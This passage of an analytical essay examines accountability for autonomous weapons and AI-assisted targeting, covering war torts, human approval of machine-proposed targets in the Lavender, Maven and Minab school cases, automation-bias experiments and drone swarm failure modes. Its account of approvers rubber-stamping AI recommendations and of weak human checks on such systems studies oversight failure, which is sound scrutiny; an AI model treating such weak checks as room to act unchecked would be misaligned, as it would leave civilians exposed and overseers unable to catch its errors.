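The families could try to sue for damages. Human Rights Watch considers whether they could do so in the United States, which is reputed to be friendly to plaintiffs. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits against the government but preserves its immunity for policy choices, wartime combat activities and claims that arise in foreign countries. If an American commander had launched the munition abroad, the ambulance case would probably fall under all three exceptions. When heirs of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued over the American warship's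 downing of the plane, their claim failed under the exception for combat activities.

Suing the manufacturer would probably fail too. A military contractor is immune if it followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Without that immunity, the families would still have to prove a defect, and the munition may have worked as its designers intended. They would need expensive experts, and the government could refuse to release the software on grounds of secrecy. Suing the state in another country's courts is unlikely to succeed either, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states are immune from such civil suits even for serious violations of international law.

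Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong for which a person or organisation can owe compensation without having committed a crime. Her proposal would make states liable for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons, so nobody would have to find a guilty individual. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in any armed conflict, whether lawful or unlawful. The families would then not have to show what the commander knew, or even that the attack broke the law. Having to pay for each destroyed ambulance would also give an army a reason to reduce the munition's errors.

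Human Rights Watch rejects a related idea, paying victims without establishing fault, as a substitute for accountability, arguing that victims are entitled to see someone punished. This objection has force when someone was careless and the payment replaces an investigation, but it is much weaker when nobody did anything wrong, because punishment would then be unjust. A larger problem with war torts is that states would have to agree to them and set up a body to hear claims, and the governments with the most weapons would expect to pay the most.

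### Amend the criminal law, or ban the weapon?

Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons to eliminate the accountability gap. McDougall objects that states should first decide whether they can tolerate the risk of unlawful deaths for which no one can be convicted, and that criminal law should follow that decision. If states decided that someone must always be liable, they could amend international criminal law instead of banning the weapons, for example by creating a crime with a lower mental element. She also argues that if every such death justified a ban, states would have to ban human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake without committing crimes.

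The comparison with soldiers weakens the claim that an accountability gap alone justifies a ban, but the claim that states can amend the law is less reassuring. McDougall, who took part in negotiations over new war crimes as a member of the Australian delegation, reports that most of the states involved wanted a weapon to be prohibited already before they would criminalize its use. In 2017, they added a war crime of using blinding lasers, which the CCW had already banned. A new crime of using certain autonomous weapons would therefore probably have to wait for a treaty ban, which is itself contested. McDougall concedes that agreement on criminal provisions may be exceedingly difficult, but doubts that a ban would be any easier.

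Lowering the mental element without changing IHL could turn an operator into a scapegoat. Bo (2025) points to aviation as a warning, because investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A court looking for someone to blame for the attack on the ambulance might similarly choose the person most directly involved in the launch.

### A gap in time

Malik and colleagues make the more modest proposal that legislatures should learn about certain autonomous operations while these are still under way. They distinguish a mens rea gap, which exists because a system can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent, from the time gap between authorising an attack and the attack itself. The time gap is 70 minutes in the ambulance case. A cyber weapon may act months after its release, and the person who approved it can say they did not know what it would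 do.

Malik and colleagues' reasoning suggests that existing law closes the time gap and leaves the mens rea gap open, although they write the reverse. An army's conduct belongs to the state, so the state remains responsible for the release however long the weapon waits. The commander's guilty mind is no easier to prove than before.

The proposal covers offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure and that run without a person approving each attack. Within 72 hours of authorising one, the government would have to tell a legislative committee with access to classified information which targets it covers, what civilian harm is foreseeable and whether anyone has assessed proportionality. The committee could question the technical reviewers in private and would then publish a redacted finding. The questioning matters because a misleading written notice is easy to produce,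 whereas several witnesses would struggle to keep a false story consistent.

Malik and colleagues checked six committees, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The exception is the American intelligence committees, which could receive one only for covert operations under intelligence law. Several of the others have access to secret material because the law keeps them away from current operations. The Pentagon must report certain lethal or capture operations against named people within 48 hours, but it reports its cyber operations to Congress only in quarterly briefings.

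Lawmakers would have to adapt the scheme for physical weapons. No committee could read a notice about every loitering munition, so the duty to notify would have to apply to the decision to field a type of munition or to use it in a particular campaign. If the notice included the 2 per cent error rate, the defence ministry could not later claim ignorance of it. A written record made before launch could likewise stop the commander from claiming ignorance. Zamani discusses "advance control directives", in which commanders set down their legal and operational intentions before deploying a weapon. These documents would give investigators dated evidence of what people knew, though they would not in themselves make anyone guilty. A government could still avoid notifying the committee by never formally deciding that an operation meets the conditions for notice, so Malik and colleagues want the duty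 to begin when the operation is authorised.

### How much of the gap is new

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. People chose the target, approved the attack and fired the guns. The US military found that some of them had violated the law of war, but it did not consider the violations war crimes because they had not meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

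Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor to whom Bo replied in 2025, argues that autonomous weapons would change little about accountability. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank does not commit a war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks an accountability gap should count against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap human soldiers already leave.

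A hypothetical comparison shows why people disagree about the size of the accountability gap. Suppose soldiers carry out ten unlawful attacks, eight by mistake and two on purpose, and courts convict someone for both deliberate attacks, leaving eight unpunished. Suppose instead that autonomous weapons in the same battles carry out six unlawful attacks, none of them intended by anyone, and courts convict nobody. The share of unlawful attacks that go unpunished rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the number falls from eight to six. Heller could cite the lower number and Human Rights Watch the higher share. The real figures are unknown, and Bo doubts that such a comparison is possible without statistics on human error in targeting.

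Bo accepts that the old gap exists but denies that anyone has to tolerate it. The law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm, and governments often lack the will to pursue the rest. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility gets lost among the people involved. The analyst who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the estimate, and each can believe that the other caused the deaths. Software involves even more people, including those who label the training data.

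Part of the gap does seem to be new. A gun crew that sees a red cross and keeps firing has the knowledge that a crime requires. When a munition's camera records the same red cross, nobody sees it, so an attack that would have been a crime if a person had carried it out becomes an accident. Software also repeats its errors, and a thousand munitions with the same fault could destroy many more ambulances than one confused crew before anybody works out why. But the munitions' logs may be better evidence than a frightened crew's memory, if the army lets investigators see them.

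The autonomous version of Kunduz might therefore end with even less accountability. The 2016 investigation identified 16 people who had made mistakes. An investigation of the ambulance strike might find a few small mistakes in different offices, or none. If the commander had been careless, she would probably face the same sort of discipline as those involved in Kunduz.

The table sets out the routes for the original ambulance case, in which the commander had no criminal purpose.

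| Route | Main obstacle | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Try the commander for a war crime | She did not intend to hit an ambulance and was not virtually certain that she would | Extend the crime to recklessness, or ban certain launches and make breaches criminal |
| Try her superiors under command responsibility | The munition is not a subordinate and commits no crime | Extend the duty of supervision to machines |
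| Try the engineers or the officials who approved the weapon | They had no criminal purpose, and there is no crime for them to assist | Punish gross carelessness in testing and approval |
| Claim against the state | The state may deny breaking any rule or refuse the court's jurisdiction | War torts, with a body to hear claims |
| Sue for damages | Immunity, secrecy and cost | Waive immunity, or set up a compensation fund |
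| Report to a legislature | Most committees may not examine current operations | Require notice within 72 hours and let committees question the reviewers |

According to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system by May 2025. An ICC ruling on whether knowingly accepting a risk to civilians can count as intent would settle much of the argument about commanders' liability. National prosecutors could test the lower standards in their own laws sooner if an army gave them the logs.

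To find out whether autonomous weapons widen the accountability gap, researchers would need investigation files on unlawful strikes by ordinary and autonomous weapons in similar conditions. They could then count how often someone had been careless, how often a court or commander punished that person, and how often victims' families received money or an explanation. Armies hold most of these files and publish few.

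## Whether people who approve machine-made targets really decide

Nobody was watching when the munition struck the ambulance. Armies that use decision-support systems say they avoid this problem because a person approves every attack. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. During the 2026 war with Iran, he confirmed that his forces used "advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

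An approval shows that someone agreed to an attack. That person really decided only if they could have noticed a mistake and stopped the strike.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

Suppose an army is looking for fighters in a city with a million adults. Drones film the streets, satellites photograph buildings, and antennas record which phones are near each other. The data are patchy. A fighter who leaves his phone at home disappears from the phone data, and if his brother borrows the phone, the brother looks like a fighter.

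Software then fuses the records, linking those that seem to be about the same person or place. It can link a phone number to a name, the name to an address, and the address to drone video of a house. If two men share a name, the software may merge their records. It may also attach an old label to a building that has since changed hands. Fusion can make weak evidence look strong, because three entries copied from one informer's tip look like three sources.

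Next, a model scores each person by how closely they resemble people whom analysts have already labelled as fighters. If the analysts wrongly labelled traffic policemen as fighters, the model will give other traffic policemen high scores too. The software ranks the candidates by score, and perhaps also by military importance and aircraft availability. A commander sets the cut-off score above which a candidate becomes a proposed target. Lowering the cut-off can add thousands of proposed targets in an afternoon without any new intelligence, so this setting may matter more than all the approvals that follow.

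The approver sees the result, such as a name, a location, a photograph, a suggested weapon and an estimate of how many civilians would die. The approver can't see how old a label is, whether the sources are independent or what evidence contradicted the result unless the designers put that information on the screen. A lawyer who reviews the same screen can check whether the attack would be lawful if the facts are right, but can't check the facts.

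### How a good classifier produces a bad list

Suppose 10,000 of the million adults are fighters, and the classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. It then flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians, so more than half of the 18,900 people on the list are civilians. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 98.9 per cent of adults correctly, although a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of them.

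The list includes so many civilians because fighters are rare in the city. If the army used the same classifier only on 1,000 people seen around rocket launchers, half of them fighters, the classifier would flag 450 fighters and 5 civilians. An error rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians will be on a list made in another.

Approvers can repair the list of 18,900 or merely sign it. The table compares two invented groups of approvers.

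| Check on the list | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| Approvers pass 98% of fighters and 95% of civilians | 8,820 | 9,405 | 52% |
| Approvers pass 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians | 8,100 | 990 | 11% |

The less careful group hardly changes the share of civilians, even though it refuses 675 proposals, which could be mistaken for diligence. The careful group needs much more time. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list in 105 hours. At half an hour a name, it would take 9,450 hours, or about 40 days for 30 people working eight-hour shifts.

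An army without that much time could raise the cut-off instead. If the classifier then found 60 per cent of fighters and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of civilians, the list would contain 6,000 fighters and 495 civilians. The army would give up a third of the fighters on its original list to remove 95 per cent of the civilians.

### Ship, battery and drone

People made deadly mistakes with computer displays and drone video long before the current systems. Not all of the inquiries into those mistakes blame excessive trust in machines.

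On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending and transmitting a military code. The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret what they saw as signs of one. This was nearly the opposite of blind faith in a computer, though writers often cite the case as an example of it. Rogers fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

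Not everyone accepted this account. David Carlson, who commanded an American frigate nearby, had judged the plane harmless and later criticised the cruiser's aggressive conduct. *Newsweek* accused the navy in 1992 of hiding that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The ship had the right information, but the captain did not get it in a form he could use. The display also made the mistake easier, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the plane was climbing.

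On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot air defence battery believed their system's mistaken classification of a British Tornado and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They could have held their fire, but they had little way to check the classification because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. The board also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, which left room for argument about how to divide the blame. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

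The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. With so few real targets and so many friendly aircraft passing Patriot radars, even a tiny rate of false alarms was likely to kill someone.

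On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A lack of time cannot explain the strike, because analysts had followed the target, a white Toyota, for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and *The New York Times* found that the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, errors in carrying it out and poor communication. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss. He found no violation of the law of war. The Pentagon punished nobody, a decision that Ahmadi's employer and others condemned.

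People rather than a scoring program had picked out the Toyota. Eight hours of video did not help them because they took each new stop the car made as evidence for what they already believed. They needed someone whose job was to look for signs that they were wrong.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army's Gospel system proposes buildings to attack, while its Lavender system deals with people. The army has openly described using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said the army's target-production system generated 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year previously.

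The main claims about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system scored people on features such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army allowed officers to adopt the lists after checking a sample and finding about 90 per cent of the names correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

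The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets legal requirements.

The two accounts conflict less about the software than they seem to, since a database that cross-references intelligence can also produce scores. They do conflict directly over how people review the names, because twenty seconds is enough to confirm someone's sex but not to examine the intelligence independently. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

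If the 90 per cent figure is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. That list would still be more accurate than the one in the million-adult example, either because fighters were more common in Gaza or because the classifier raised fewer false alarms. But the figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham's sources said that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry whom they did not regard as fighters. If the checkers also counted such employees as militants, the true error rate was higher. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree with each other, but without the approval logs outsiders cannot tell how typical 20-second approvals were.

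### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. The same article reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. In 2024 Bloomberg reported a similar figure for Maven at one US Army corps, whose soldiers got 84 per cent right. These figures measure how well things like tanks are recognised in images, not the accuracy of the 2026 target lists, which also draw on databases that people have compiled.

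Emelia Probasco studied the same corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She reported that about 20 people using Maven could do the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Officials have confirmed only part of what the press has reported about the use of AI in the Iran operations. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Centcom spokesman, told her that AI helped with the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He would not name the tools, but unnamed people familiar with the operations said they included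 Maven and, within it, Anthropic's Claude. Military Times reports, without naming a source, that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is true, the software was used in the legal check as well as the search for targets.

The best-documented failure is the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. There is no final count of the dead (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), but published figures range from more than 150 to 175, most of them children. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Reuters reported in March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

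The fullest account of what happened inside Centcom is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and an American database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old classification into Maven with other possible targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

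In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare such lists. The officials said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, the approvers were relying on a check that nobody was making.

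The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have reviewed the school. After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. They looked for signs of civilians around proposed targets and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the school. Such a review was not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether it would have raised doubts.

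Checking each of the 1,000 first-day targets for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, which is little more than a week of hard work for ten people or about three months for one. The school was also a fixed building. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor's statement that missiles hit it at 10.45 a.m., an hour into the operation. The hurry to approve targets came from the White House's demand for an overwhelming first strike, and nothing about the school itself forced anyone to approve it in minutes.

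A UN fact-finding mission has independently confirmed some of this. It concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that strayed from the neighbouring base. It also found that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. The mission considered the attack reckless, though courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime conviction. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

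The role of AI is less certain than that of the bad data. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had supplied the stale information. Craig Jones, an academic at Newcastle University, said nobody could yet rule out that AI had mistaken the school for a military target. No published evidence supports that possibility, and the old database entry is enough to explain the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) rightly points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose to attack a school on its own. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is more plausible, but it comes from the same unnamed officials, and the many articles that repeat it add no independent evidence.

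The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had the correct information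 in front of them. Giving approvers access to the evidence may therefore not be enough to prevent this bias.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a supposed human analyst or a supposed AI system, and were given varying descriptions of the adviser's competence. The researchers then checked whether people changed their answers.

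People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. A short introductory course for officers could therefore increase automation bias if it gives them confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, without pressure from a commander or enemy fire, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real headquarters.

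Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no useful information. Participants still reversed their judgement in most of the cases where it disagreed, and became considerably less accurate. The images disappeared before the robot spoke, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore better resembles the position of an approver who sees a drone's video for a few seconds than that of one who can replay it.

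Professional training does not remove the problem, at least among doctors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The study is small and did not involve war, but doctors diagnosing a written case have more time and calmer surroundings than most targeting officers.

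These experiments make it likely that some approvers will accept bad proposals they would have rejected on their own, but the experiments cannot show how often this happens in war. Most also leave out the opposite error of rejecting good advice, such as when an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a school.

### What the approver needs

Supporters of decision-support software reasonably argue that it could make approval more of a decision. The evidence about Minab was easy to find, since the school had its own website and was active on social media. No officer could check a thousand targets for such evidence in one night, but software could, and it could put a warning at the top of the page. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that, after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies,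 and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If that is true, the check that some staff had expected from Maven was technically possible.

Software can also record what an approver opened, how long they looked and what they refused. But these benefits depend on how an army uses the time the software saves. Hawkins said that AI freed analysts to verify targets. According to the investigators, Centcom used the saved time to hit more targets sooner, with fewer people to check them.

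More time helps only if approvers have something to check the recommendation against. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need evidence that did not pass through the same database. At Minab, a second officer reading the same Maven page would have seen the same wrong label. A recent satellite image, opened before anyone saw the recommendation, could have shown the football pitch. Asking approvers to record their own view first would also make it harder for them to talk themselves into agreeing with the software, although Holbrook's experiment suggests that some would still change their minds.

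The approver must also be able to refuse. Nearly every officer has the formal authority to do so, but refusing is difficult if the commander wants a thousand strikes by morning and the officer has to explain each delay. Approving a target has no consequences for the officer unless the strike later goes wrong. An army could reverse this incentive by treating a target as unapproved until someone records a positive reason to believe it is valid, and by not using the number of approved targets to measure performance.

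Without these conditions, a formal approval can itself do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers. If a captain with 72 seconds to decide approves the school as a target, her name is in the log and an investigator can easily find her. The people who left the 2019 note in a separate system, cut the review team and demanded a thousand targets in a day are harder to find, and each can point out that a human made the final decision.

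The captain may still deserve some blame if she skipped a check she could have made. But if the army gave her no means of checking, it can punish her for a mistake she could not have caught, and the victims' families may see someone blamed without learning why their children died. Rules that require only a human in the loop would not prevent this, and the definition agreed in Geneva leaves out decision-support systems.

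### How to find out

Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army could test whether its own officers catch bad targets, without revealing secrets to an enemy. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A targeting headquarters could likewise plant false proposals, such as a school still labelled as a military site, and remove any approved ones before they reach a launch crew.

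Suppose a test mixes planted false targets, such as schools, with genuine proposals. If officers approved 98 per cent of the genuine proposals and 95 per cent of the planted ones, their approval would be close to worthless, however sincere. If they approved only 10 per cent of the planted ones, it would be a real safeguard. A low refusal rate alone is weaker evidence that approval is worthless, because earlier staff may already have removed the bad proposals. The test should run at wartime speed, since officers who catch every planted school in a quiet week may miss most of them on the first day of a war.

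Investigators would need the logs to examine past strikes. They could compare the time spent on each target with the evidence the approver opened, and check whether strikes approved in seconds went wrong more often than those approved in half an hour. In the Minab case, they could find out whether anyone opened a recent image of the school and whether Maven showed the date of its classification. They could also count how many of the proposed first-day targets officers rejected and find out the reasons.

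## Whether the effects of a drone swarm can be foreseen and limited

A commander who releases a drone swarm approves an area, a period, a target profile and software, and may learn only afterwards what the drones attacked. An officer who approves an attack on one building, by contrast, can look for a recent photograph of it. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A swarm's effects are easier to limit than to anticipate. Although engineers cannot predict which truck a particular drone will hit, they can make it very unlikely that the drone will hit anything outside a certain valley.

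### How simple rules move a group

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drones in disaster response, explains that a swarm has no central controller. Each drone follows fairly simple local rules, and together the drones produce complex behaviour. The best-known rules come from computer animation. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock realistically by having each bird keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the group. No bird had a planned route. A drone can apply the same rules many times a second, using positions that its neighbours broadcast or that its own camera measures.

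The drones also have to divide up the targets, and one way is an auction without an auctioneer. Each drone works out a bid for each target, such as its flying time there, and broadcasts it. It keeps a list of the best bids it has received, passes the list to its neighbours and gives up any target for which another drone has a better bid. After a few rounds the lists agree, which engineers call consensus.

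Suppose ten drones follow the rule "take the best target that no other drone has claimed", and there are six rocket launchers in the area. Six drones claim the launchers. The other four claim the next-best candidates, which may be lorries that the software rates as 60 per cent likely to be launchers. The swarm then attacks doubtful targets, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so once the launchers run out. Movement rules can also have unexpected effects. If one drone follows a lorry and the others have to stay close to it, the whole group may end up over the village where the lorry stops. A legal reviewer who read the rules one at a time could approve them all and miss both results. Once somebody has thought of these problems, engineers can fix the first with a minimum score for targets and the second with a fixed boundary.

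### When the links fail

Jamming can split a swarm into two groups that no longer receive each other's messages. Each group may then hold its own auction to assign a drone to the same launcher, and the second drone may strike after rescuers have arrived. A shared limit of 20 attacks can become 40 if each group keeps its own count. It is safer to enforce the limit through how the drones are armed before launch, for example by giving only 20 of them one warhead each and using the rest to search.

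Designers also have to choose what a drone does when it is cut off. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains a satellite signal. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described more dangerous choices in December 2026. He said that when jamming stops some Russian drones from identifying their target, they search for one for as long as they have fuel, while other versions can strike without precise identification. Returning home is much safer for the people below, but if an army programs its drones to do so whenever they lose their link, the enemy can easily turn them back by cutting it.

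### Swarms and crowds

Many drones launched together are not necessarily a swarm. In an undated interview with the defence publisher Janes, a Colonel Pavlenko said that Russia launched hundreds of drones simultaneously but that they did not reach the target area together after flying 200 kilometres. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that people often call these mass attacks swarms, although the Ukrainian software company Swarmer uses a narrower definition. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia now uses mesh networks in long-range drones. A swarm may need a mesh network to relay data between drones, but relaying data does not divide up targets among them.

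One drone's mistake can spread through a swarm, whereas it would stay with that drone if the drones operated separately. For example, a drone that mislabels a bus as a launcher may share that label with nearby drones, which may treat it as confirmed.

### Two errors on average

Suppose a swarm carries out 200 attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting something the software has misidentified. The commander should expect two errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Missions with many errors would be rare, with five or more errors in about one mission in 20 and ten or more in about one in 25,000.

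A shared software fault, such as one that makes farm trailers look like launchers in low winter sun, produces a different pattern. The table compares three invented swarms that each carry out 200 attacks per mission.

| How the errors arise | Average errors per mission | Missions with any error | Errors in a bad mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack has an independent 1% chance of error | 2 | 87% | Rarely more than 5 |
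| In 1 mission in 20, a shared fault spoils 20% of attacks | 2 | 5% | About 40 |
| In 1 mission in 100, a shared fault spoils every attack | 2 | 1% | 200 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 1 per cent error rate for all three swarms, and ordinary testing might not distinguish them. If testers flew the third swarm on 20 missions, they would record 4,000 attacks and have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no errors. They would need about 300 missions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. More attacks per mission would not help, because the fault depends on the conditions of the mission. Testers would do better to deliberately vary the sun, snow, smoke and terrain.

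The commander of the first swarm can foresee roughly how many mistakes it will make, but not who will suffer them. This doesn't excuse her, just as Himmelreich's killer isn't excused by being unable to control which captive dies. An investigator can ask her whether hitting the other 198 targets justified about two wrong strikes, and whether a smaller attack would have been enough. If she has good answers, she may not deserve blame, but she still owes the victims an explanation.

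When all the weapons have the same fault, others besides the commander share the blame. A commander who read only "1 per cent" in the test report had little reason to expect 40 wrong strikes in a day. The testers who flew every trial in summer may be more to blame, and so may a manufacturer that reported the average error rate but not how the errors cluster. But anyone who releases 200 weapons with the same software can foresee that they might fail together, so a commander who set no limit on the number of attacks is still partly to blame. A court might still be unable to convict her, because even an 87 per cent chance may fall short of the ICC's "virtual certainty" standard.

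### Libya and Gaza

The UN panel's lines about the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya do not show that it attacked anyone by itself, and they do not describe a swarm. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints them with an article from The Verge, a technology site. The Verge took the panel to mean that the drones caused the retreating troops to have "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, those words come straight after a reference to Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to those systems, not the troops. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer whom The Verge quotes, pointed out that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to say what caused any particular death.

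The drones Israel used in Gaza in 2021 were more plausibly a swarm, but less plausibly an autonomous weapon. According to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, small groups of quadcopters watched southern Gaza, each drone covering an assigned area. When they detected a rocket or mortar launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the source. An officer said the unit flew more than 30 sorties. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat* adds that a person issued the commands. Defense Update says the paratroop company's drones could also attack, but does not establish that they did so in that campaign. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert quoted by UAS Vision, doubted that this was clearly the world's first swarm attack. In most of these accounts the swarm did ISR work, so a mistake by the drones could have led other forces to fire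 at the wrong place.

### Ukraine and Russia to late 2026

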